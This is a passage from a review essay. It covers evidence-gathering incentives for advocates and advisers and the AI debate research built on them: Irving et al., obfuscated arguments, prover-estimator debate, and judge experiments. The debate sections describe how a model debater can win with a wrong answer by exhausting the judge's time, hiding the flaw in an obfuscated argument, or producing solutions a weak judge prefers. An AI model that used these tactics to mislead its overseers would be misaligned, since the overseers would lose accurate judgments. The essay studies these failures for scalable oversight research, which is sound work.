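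In this simplified version, the advantage disappears if the advocates are equally well informed, because the committee then learns nothing from their silence. It also depends on the committee knowing who has better access to the records. The advocates do better here than one investigator of average ability, but not better than an honest adviser who could make both searches, who would be wrong only 3.5% of the time.

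### Advocates who check each other

Two opposed advisers also each have a reason to look for what the other has hidden or distorted. Palumbo (2006), in *Optimal duplication of effort in advocacy systems*, builds on Dewatripont and Tirole's model. She finds that advocates monitor each other efficiently, which leaves less room for manipulation. In her model, this is better than penalising detected manipulation or setting up an agency to monitor a nonpartisan adviser.

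If A leaves the report about the dying patient out of its summary, B can win by finding it, so paying B to win also gives it a reason to check for missing evidence. A separate inspector for a nonpartisan adviser would need its own reward. If the inspector earned money only by catching the adviser withholding evidence, and the adviser was usually honest, the inspector would seldom earn anything and might stop looking.

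B also knows what kind of omission to look for. Iossa and Palumbo make this point about parties who can appeal against a possibly biased decision-maker. Each party knows that anything its opponent hides would have helped its own side, but it can't tell which side a nonpartisan investigator's omission would have helped. Iossa and Palumbo therefore favour evidence from opposed parties when the decision-maker has wide discretion, and from an investigator when fixed rules leave less to monitor.

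The drawback is that two advocates may read the same hundred files. If A was honest, B's reading adds only reassurance.

### Why a scored adviser leaves things out

An adviser paid for accuracy reports its probability honestly but gains nothing by handing over the evidence behind it. Suppose it finds the tool works well on surgical wards and badly on wards for the elderly, and puts the chance of a favourable review at 0.6. If writing a full account of the two kinds of ward takes the adviser any effort, it will send only the number, and the committee will miss the chance to expand the tool's use on surgical wards alone.

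The adviser who hid one of two conflicting findings did so because disclosing both would have lost it a payment. Here the adviser is indifferent between disclosing its evidence and withholding it, so a small payment for attaching the evidence, or a rule that unsupported forecasts earn nothing, may be enough. The committee would still have to check that the evidence was complete, since an adviser could attach two files and withhold the rest.

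The adviser stops being indifferent if its evidence could earn more later. This can happen when advisers take turns updating a shared forecast and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, study this scheme as a model of prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. An adviser may do better to say nothing on earlier turns, but it is always honest on its last turn, since nothing it says then can affect its later pay.

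### Speaking early or waiting

The best time to speak depends on whether the advisers' pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, Chen and Waggoner suggest that a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because both give much of the same warning. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, which neither reading shows alone.

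Suppose A has a chance to report before B and another after, and each has one of the independent 80% signs from the earlier examples. The first report earns 0.09 and the second 0.042, so A earns more than twice as much by reporting first. Together they earn 0.132 in either order, so each can gain only at the other's expense.

Now suppose the review will go against the tool only if the tool and the ward monitors use different units. A can look up the tool's units and B can look up the monitors'. The tool and the monitors each use the newer units with probability 0.6, independently of each other, so the starting chance of a mismatch is 0.48. The first report moves this chance to 0.4 or 0.6 and earns only 0.0096 on average. The second shows whether the units differ and earns 0.24. A should therefore stay silent on its first turn and report after B does, which earns A almost the whole reward.

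Chen and Waggoner show that this pattern is general, provided others can work out an adviser's evidence from its forecast. If the pieces of evidence are strong substitutes, meaning that even partial or blurred versions of them are substitutes, advisers reveal everything as soon as they can. If the pieces are strong complements, defined in the same way, advisers wait as long as they can. Whenever the pieces are not strong substitutes, there is some speaking order in which advisers won't all be honest immediately.

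*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a simple test for when speaking first or waiting is a stable choice for A under the logarithmic rule. Speaking first and revealing everything is stable if the two findings are independent once the true outcome is known, like two separate readings of the same patient's condition. Waiting is stable if the findings are independent before the outcome is known, like the two choices of units.

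If each set of units were equally likely to be new or old, no one could learn anything from the forecasts alone. A's finding would leave its forecast of a mismatch at 0.5. B couldn't tell from that number what A had found, so B's forecast would stay at 0.5 too. Together the advisers would know the complete answer, but the committee would see the same two forecasts as if neither had found anything. If A announced the actual units on its first turn, A would earn nothing and B would earn the whole reward of 0.25.

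Changing the scoring rule may not fix this. Chen and Waggoner find that designers can't in general choose a rule that turns a given set of evidence into substitutes. The committee could give each adviser only one turn, which would remove any reason to wait. But with the original odds, the adviser who spoke first would earn only 0.0096, and wouldn't search at all if searching cost more than that.

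Shared pay works better here than it did for overlapping evidence, where it encouraged free-riding. If both advisers earn the score of the committee's final forecast and B has looked up the monitors' units, A's search raises its own pay by 0.24. A then gains by searching and by telling the committee exactly what it found. But if only one adviser searches, its pay rises by just 0.0096, so each may stay idle because it expects the other to, as with Stephenson's two advisers.

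## Laboratory experiments with people

In the models so far, advisers do only as much work as their pay or their opinions make worthwhile. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way, because the experimenter can set advisers' pay, count their searches, and compare what they report with what they found. The drawback is that the advisers are usually students playing for small sums.

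### Buying facts for a client or for the court

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested the claim that advocates investigate more thoroughly than nonpartisans. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case in which Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than he needed to defend himself.

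Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, and could buy as many as they liked each time. They paid in points, and believed that the points they had left at the end would partly determine how much money they earned. Each new fact cost more than the last, to reflect the way a real investigator finds the easiest evidence first. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

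Half the students were "client-centred" advocates. The experimenters told them to advance one party's interests and said that their pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The other half were "court-centred", or nonpartisan. The experimenters told them to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. Their pay didn't depend on the verdict, but they weren't paid for accuracy either. Since they lost points for every fact they bought, they would have earned the most by buying nothing.

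They nevertheless bought 22 facts each on average, about the same as the advocates. The experimenters also controlled how many facts favoured the advocate's client. For pairs of nonpartisans, the experimenters picked one party to count as the client. The table gives the average number of facts each student bought.

| Share of facts favouring the client | Advocates | Nonpartisans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
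| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The advocates searched harder than the nonpartisans when most of the evidence was against their client, but not otherwise.

This gives limited support to the prediction that advocates search more, and the pattern differs from what Dewatripont and Tirole's model would suggest. Suppose that in the model advocate A finds evidence 15% of the time and B finds it 45% of the time. With a search cost of 1, A would need a payment of 12.12 to search and B would need only 2.61. If both were offered the same amount, A, who has the weaker case, would give up first. However, a single finding can win the case in that model, whereas each fact the students found added to their case. Lind and colleagues suggest that favourable facts were especially valuable to an advocate who had few of them, while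 a nonpartisan could stop once they felt sure of their view.

Advocates with weak cases did extra work, but it didn't make up for their shortage of favourable facts. When 25% of the facts favoured their client, advocates found about 6.5 favourable facts, compared with about 14 when 75% did.

The experiment can't show whether the advocates were responding to their instructions or to their pay, because the two always changed together. It also doesn't test the prediction that a nonpartisan paid for changing the decision will stop early, since the nonpartisans' pay didn't depend on the decision.

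### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to persuade someone else of a particular view. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, participants watched videos of a man called Mark and wrote essays about him. Among those paid to make him seem likeable, people who saw flattering videos first stopped watching sooner than people who saw unflattering ones first. The opposite was true of those paid to make him seem unlikeable.

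The law students with strong cases likewise bought fewer facts than those with weak ones. In both experiments, people arguing for one side stopped searching sooner when the evidence suited them. If A is arguing to expand the hospital's tool and the first four files it opens are success stories, it may not open a fifth.

Stopping early can slant a report even if the adviser hides nothing. Suppose half of all files favour the tool, and A stops after one file if it is favourable but otherwise opens two more. Half the time, A reports one favourable file out of one. The rest of the time, it reports one out of three on average. The average share of favourable files in its reports is 67% rather than 50%. A committee that knows how many files A opened can allow for this by giving little weight to a single favourable file.

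Smith and colleagues also found that participants convinced themselves of what they were paid to argue, which made them more persuasive. If an adviser had convinced itself in this way, asking for its sincere opinion wouldn't remove the slant.

Soldà (2020) reports a similar effect on people's opinions of their own performance. Participants who expected to have to persuade others were more likely to overestimate how well they had done. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways more likely to bring good news. The confidence they gained made them more persuasive. The study is weaker evidence about advisers, who usually investigate something other than themselves.

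The usual explanation is that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) question whether self-deception is the cause. A simpler possibility is that someone who has spent an hour collecting reasons to like Mark remembers more of those reasons than any others.

### What advisers pass on

Being an advocate affected what the law students disclosed much more than how hard they searched. Lind and colleagues measured disclosure with an index that is 0 if a student passed on the same mix of facts they had found, and 1 if they tilted the mix as far as possible towards their client. The advocates averaged about 0.90 and the nonpartisans about 0.04.

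This strongly supports the prediction that advocates hide more. It also fits the earlier distinction between advocates and advisers who merely hold a different opinion. Che and Kartik's adviser discloses very bad news because it wants the right decision, but these advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. They seem to have known they were being selective, since they rated their own conduct as less fair and more biased than the nonpartisans rated theirs.

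The nonpartisans presented a balanced set of facts even though they had no financial reason to. An instruction may therefore be enough to get evidence from a person who gains nothing by withholding it.

The advocates were slightly less one-sided when their opponent was also an advocate, averaging 0.85 on the index instead of 0.95. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students were so eager to win that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence was on their side tended to pass on more damaging facts.

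In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) changed the advisers' pay without assigning them a side. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, divided into estimators and advisers. The estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

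One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, as with the shared score described earlier. Two other groups received verdict pay, earning more when the estimator's answer was high, whether or not it was right. In one of these two groups, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid from a note under the suggestion.

Every adviser also made a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate, so the experimenters could compare the advice with what the adviser believed. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

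| Adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Compared with adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate answer | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high answer, estimator not told | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high answer, estimator told | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

The advisers paid for accuracy were honest, but their suggestions for the jars were $1.68 too low on average, while those of the advisers secretly paid for high answers were $2.00 too high. An overseer who checked only the average error might think the two groups were about equally reliable. The private estimates show that the first group was mistaken and the second was exaggerating.

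The advisers paid for high answers also gave somewhat higher private estimates, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the exaggeration was probably deliberate. People may find it easier to talk themselves into liking a stranger than into misjudging a jar they have held.

Cain and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about search, because looking at a jar took no effort and nobody measured how carefully the advisers looked. A suggested value also isn't hard evidence, because the advisers could make up a number, and no rival was there to contradict them. The stakes were modest, with participants earning about $10 an hour.

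### Whether overseers make allowances

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators were told about the advisers' pay. Che and Kartik's overseer knows the adviser's opinion and allows for it, which suggests that this disclosure should have protected the estimators. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

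Cain and colleagues conclude that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the bias. In a related experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, while others read that it was random. The students' answers shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

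Laws that require public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results outside the laboratory. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

Overseers can also be too trusting when an adviser says nothing. In Milgrom and Roberts's argument, a sceptical committee treats silence about the number of missed deaths as an admission of the worst. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this kind of reasoning and found that the people receiving information weren't suspicious enough of silence, so those with something to hide didn't always disclose it. When the experimenters revealed the hidden information after every round,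 behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. An overseer may therefore learn to be sceptical, but only by finding out what advisers kept back in earlier cases, so a hospital committee that makes one such decision a year would learn slowly.

Shin's argument for opposed parties also depends on what the overseer infers when neither side proves its case. The overseer should then rule against the side that had the better chance of finding proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact was never revealed, and found that the people deciding didn't reason this way. Those who heard the parties present the case were more likely to split the disputed money equally than those who led the inquiry themselves.

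The published version was *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004). Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) report in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* that it found the judge-led procedure more accurate in these cases too, contrary to Shin's prediction. They think the equal splits support Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that advocates lead to moderate outcomes. At the hospital, the committee might leave the tool where it is because neither side has proved its case, even if the manufacturer's adviser had much better access to the records.

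### What a rival brings out

Two one-sided reports can together give an overseer a balanced picture. Lind and colleagues combined the facts that each pair of students passed on. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of facts favouring the first side, followed by the percentage favouring the other.

| Pair of lawyers | Judge's facts when those found were 50–50 | Judge's facts when those found were 25–75 |
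|---|---|---|
| Two nonpartisans | About 50–50 | About 25–75 |
| Two advocates | About 50–50 | 36–64 |
| Advocate for the first side, and a nonpartisan | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Advocate for the second side, and a nonpartisan | 40–60 | 12–88 |

With balanced evidence, the two advocates' omissions cancelled out. With unbalanced evidence, the advocates made the weaker side look stronger than it was, because its advocate searched harder. That advocate bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful, while the opponent bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. If each advocate passed on only the helpful ones, about 35% of the facts that reached the judge would favour the weaker side, close to the 36% observed. If both had bought the same number, the figure would have been 25%.

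Lind and colleagues think this may protect against an unlucky sample of evidence. If the early facts happen to make a good case look weak, its advocate will keep looking. But if the case really is weak, the judge will think it stronger than it is. The experiment doesn't show which effect matters more, because it measured the evidence that reached the judge, not whether the verdict was right.

Pairing an advocate with a nonpartisan gave a slanted picture whichever side the advocate was on. The nonpartisan passed on facts for both sides, so didn't offset the advocate's omissions. A hospital committee that heard from the manufacturer's adviser and one neutral adviser would also get a slanted picture.

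The advocates didn't give the judge more facts, either. The average number of different facts ranged from about 18 to 20, with no reliable difference between the kinds of pair.

In Lind and colleagues' experiment, both lawyers drew on the same pool of facts, but real rivals may know different things. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) tested how much this matters in an experiment that Guerra and colleagues summarise. The party who deserved to lose had information that would discredit its case. In one version, nobody else knew anything about it. In another, the party who deserved to win had a clue to what it was.

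The experimenters compared two procedures. In one, the parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and a referee only made the decision. In the other, the referee controlled the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses. When the information was completely private, the referee-led procedure revealed more of it and produced more accurate decisions. When the rival party had a clue about the information, the party-led procedure did better on both measures.

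This is direct evidence that an opponent's help depends on what the opponent already knows. If B has heard a nurse complain about a missed patient, it can look for the matching incident report. If B has heard nothing, the committee may do better to question A directly. The result covers only disclosure, because the experimenters gave the parties their information instead of making them search for it. The two procedures also differed in who controlled the inquiry, so the experiment doesn't compare verdict pay with accuracy pay.

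Competition may also make advisers more truthful. Guerra and colleagues cite an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) in which competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved the jurors' decisions.

### Spending to beat a rival

Some of what rivals spend may go towards winning without uncovering anything. Guerra and colleagues measured this kind of spending among 234 students in Lausanne. In each round, one student played a doctor and another played a patient suing for 100 units of play money. Both knew whether the doctor had been careful. Each decided how much to spend on the case. The side in the right had a head start, which was added to its spending, and the side with the higher total won. The head start was 20 units in the party-led version and 70 in the judge-led version, where it represented the judge's own inquiries.

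When the students had no option to settle out of court, they spent an average of 53.1 units each in the party-led version and 40.6 in the judge-led version. The model predicted 40 and 15. In the party-led version, two rivals together spent about 106 units in a dispute over 100. Students who tried to settle and failed spent more, 74.6 and 50.9 units, perhaps because they were angry or because the toughest negotiators ended up in court.

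The judge-led version also produced more accurate verdicts, but the larger head start for the correct side would tend to increase accuracy. The stakes were tiny, with 100 units worth 0.36 Swiss francs. Inexperience probably explains some of the overspending, since spending fell by about 0.8 units with each round and was about 18 units lower in the second set of 20 rounds than in the first.

In Lind and colleagues' experiment, advocates could spend points only on facts, and overall they put in about as much effort as the nonpartisans. The litigants in Guerra and colleagues' experiment spent more than the model predicted, but they could spend only on trying to win. Real advocates can do both, so an overseer can't assume that a hard-working advocate is looking for evidence.

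## AI debate, in which models are rewarded for winning the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to win arguments in front of a human judge, in the hope that telling the truth would be the best way to win. The proposal was meant for tasks too complicated for a person to assess directly. For example, someone who can't check a proof thousands of pages long may still be able to settle a dispute about one line of it.

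### The debate game

Two models receive a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. Unlike advocates, the models choose which answers to defend and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But they are still rewarded for winning the verdict, and the rewards are zero-sum. After training, a developer can ask a model for its answer and skip the debate.

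The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a model that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will make honest answers more common. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test, since it may hold in some settings but not others.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them can't change the judge's mind again. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska.

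Neither debater lists everything they know about beaches or the weather. The judge hears one line of argument and relies on each debater to choose the strongest reply at every step. If both debaters argue well, the judge can therefore reach the right answer without hearing most of the evidence.

The hospital committee could use this method to check a count. Suppose A claims that 6,000 of last year's 65,536 alerts were justified. A must also give a count for each half of the log. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and B picks a wrong one. A then splits that half in two, and so on. After 16 splits they are arguing about a single alert, and the committee has to open only one patient's file.

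Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. They prove that if a debate has enough turns and the models play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can decide only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

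The proof places no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the alert example, B can pick the half with the wrong count only if it has counted the justified alerts in both halves, and the proof assumes it can do this however many alerts there are. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions whether the result means people could supervise models on such problems, and argues that theorists should concentrate on what models can learn.

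Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that had learned to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing real pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
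|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement with four pixels came from requiring the lying debater to commit to one answer. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. The experiment therefore tested whether the honest debater wins when both sides play well, but not whether training would produce honesty.

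### When the judge runs out of time

A debater can win with a wrong answer if the right one takes too long to prove. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which each side can reveal only a limited number of facts. The debaters can't lie about those facts, and each one's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

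Suppose the question is whether the tool works on all ten wards, and it does. The judge initially gives each ward an independent 50% chance of success, and each debater can reveal three facts. An honest debater shows three successful wards, and its opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that the other seven wards are all successes at 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

The winning answer is therefore "almost certainly not", even though nobody has named a ward where the tool fails. Two debaters who play well will both give this answer, and neither will have a reason to correct it.

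The judge could avoid the mistake by asking why the opponent never named a failing ward, since naming one would have settled the debate. But Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores that debaters choose what to show, so it lacks the scepticism of Milgrom and Roberts's well-informed overseer. Longer debates also help. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, the right answer wins, but if they have room for even one fact fewer, the judge can be badly wrong.

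A debater can also waste its opponent's turns. Suppose B shows that the March records came from a faulty server, which seems to make them worthless. A must then use a turn to show that the hospital restored them from a backup. If each reply takes longer than the objection it answers, B can keep objecting until time runs out.

Debates work better when the evidence consists of independent items that add up, such as patients who each count for or against the tool. Each side then shows its strongest items. The judge's error, measured on a suitable scale, is the difference between the evidence that each side leaves unshown. If A has ten equally strong cases and B has five, but each can show only three, the judge sees a tie.

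Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers would greatly change the debaters' rewards, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth.

### When neither side can find the flaw

An honest debater can lose even with plenty of time, because it may be able to tell that an argument is wrong but not where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, attribute this objection to 2020 work by Barnes and note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

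In Barnes's example, A claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. B can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find the factors, so B can't tell which range to challenge. A can't tell either, but it can make the false argument without finding the factors.

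Suppose A claims that the tool harmed nobody, and splits this into ten claims, one for each ward. B can tell from the total number of deaths that one of them is false, but finding out which would take either adviser months. If B must pick one to challenge, it has a 90% chance of choosing a true one and losing.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) offered an earlier remedy in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their method lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with far more. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, so they can't save work by narrowing the dispute to one point.

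In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, still divides its argument into smaller claims. B, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and for each combination of claims, instead of having to find the false one. A then picks one claim and bets that B's probability for it is too low or too high.

If A bets that B's probability for a claim is too low, A's reward is the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false) minus that probability. If A bets that it is too high, the sign is reversed. B gets the negative of A's reward. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet. In earlier rounds, the outcome is a random draw from the more detailed probabilities that B gives next, so A can gain reward if B's estimates are inconsistent with each other. A also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how closely B's first estimate agrees with A's answer.

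In the ward example, B can say that each claim has a 90% chance of being true but that there is no chance all ten are true. If A bets that 90% is too low for some ward, it has a 90% chance of winning 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its expected gain is zero. If it bets that 90% is too high, the expected gain is also zero. A therefore earns no reward for its false claim, even though B never found the ward where the tool did harm.

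B's reward here resembles a reward for accuracy, because B is penalised when A can predict the direction of B's mistakes. But this method doesn't require a known correct answer to the original question, only a human judgement of one small claim at the end.

B could use the same method against a true argument. Suppose all ten claims are true, but B gives each a 95% chance of being true and arranges its doubts so that the chance of one claim being false is 50%. A can challenge only one claim, and proving it true earns A just 0.05. The protocol therefore raises the stakes in each round by a factor ρ, which measures how easily small doubts about the parts can overturn the whole argument.

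For an argument that fails if any one of ten claims is false, ρ is 10. ρ is much lower when the evidence overlaps. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The supporting studies contain four separate groups of that size, so ρ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) analyzes the same measure under its mathematical name, fractional block sensitivity.

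Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest A can count on a positive reward if it can answer all its smaller claims and its argument has a low enough ρ. If B has somewhat more computing power, a dishonest A can't do much better than chance, even with an unstable argument. An honest A with only unstable arguments may lose, so the method rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

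The guarantees require much more computing for complex arguments. A's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. When ρ is 10, each extra level divides that reward by ten, and B needs about a hundred times as much computing to keep its errors smaller than the reward. The bound on B's computing also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion.

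The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Even the corrected theorem concerns debaters who respond almost perfectly to each other's strategies, and reinforcement learning may not produce such debaters.

### Choosing how to pick the winner

The judge can also reduce the incentive to lie by choosing a better rule for deciding who wins. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or hurt productivity. Two biased economists know all the past cases, but the politician has time to check only four from each.

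Suppose one economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight. Both can supply four, so the politician learns nothing by counting what they submit. But the politician could say in advance that cases from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of the name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

Heckett and Conitzer also propose ranking all possible submissions at random and announcing the ranking in advance. The economist whose submission ranks higher wins. One economist can make 35,960 different sets of four cases and the other can make only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time.

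This rule would also give the hospital's advisers a strong reason to search. An adviser that has found only four supporting files can submit one set, while one that has found eight can submit 70. Against an opponent with eight files, going from four files to eight raises an adviser's chance of winning from about 1% to 50%. However, the rule favours the side with more files, even if the other side's files describe more serious harm. The overseer also has to verify each file and commit to the rule beforehand.

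A random ranking works well only when the right side usually has far more evidence. Heckett and Conitzer show that determining whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

### Experiments up to 2024

In their reading experiment, Michael and colleagues scored the judges as well as the debaters. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The researchers ranked judges by average score but paid them by the hour.

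Under this rule, a judge should ask for another round when it is worth more than 0.05. For example, a judge who is 90% sure might think there is a one-in-seven chance that another round will lower their confidence to 60%, and otherwise expect it to rise to 95%. That round is worth about 0.085, so the judge should continue. In practice, judges often stopped too soon, including in a third of the debates they got wrong.

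Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so the benefit of debate depended on how well the honest side argued.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

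*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped judges who couldn't see the story, but the advantage shrank when judges could see it. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, included mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

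In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate copies of themselves. The judge again saw only the quotations the debaters revealed. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, none of the other methods they tested produced a significant improvement of this kind. They also trained the judge to give realistic probabilities, because the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time.

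The gains up to 2024 were therefore clearest when the debaters had text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may help more by revealing hidden evidence than by helping a judge reason about evidence already in view. This is encouraging for a hospital committee that won't read the records. But the stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged only about 28,000 characters and both debaters could read all of the text, so finding the evidence was much easier than it would be in a year of hospital files.

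### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer defend its solution.

The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

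| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

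In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected barely changed. The reduction would matter in training, because a judge that approves a wrong solution rewards the model for its mistake.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had given its view, and summarised its disagreement instead of testing it. The study covered only five pairs and used different tasks for the strongest models, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

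Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The judge got almost all the benefit from the critic's first statement, so a developer could save money by asking for only one critique.

These results provide little evidence about debaters with opposed interests, because the critic could agree with the proposer, both could win, and the experiment didn't train either of them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the work, acknowledges in its discussion that this form of debate isn't adversarial. In the hospital example, the critic would be closer to a nonpartisan who checks A's report than to an advocate for the other side.

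### Choosing the answers a judge prefers

A critic that helps an untrained model might be less useful once the model learns which solutions the judge scores highly. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitates this learning without changing the model, by having it write many solutions and favouring those with the highest scores.

This kind of selection can make answers worse. Suppose one in ten of a model's solutions is wrong in a way that the judge finds more convincing than any correct solution. If the model writes one solution, it has a 10% chance of submitting such an error. If it writes 20 and submits the judge's favourite, the chance rises to 88%.

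The researchers ran the main experiment on 28 programming problems, formal mathematical proofs, and visual puzzles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open model as the judge. Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it made solutions more likely to win the judge's approval but less likely to be correct.

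Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer more time to think instead worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on proofs.

Arcadia Alignment also selected the critiques that were most likely to make the proposer lose. An opponent's incentive to win should matter here, but the selection made no clear difference to accuracy compared with an ordinary critic whose critiques weren't selected.

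The result may not carry over to actual training. The experiment used few questions, the estimates became noisy when the researchers applied strong selection to both sides, and the debaters couldn't reason privately before speaking. The method also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a model would learn tricks that work on the judge across many questions. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment avoids this last limitation by training the debaters.

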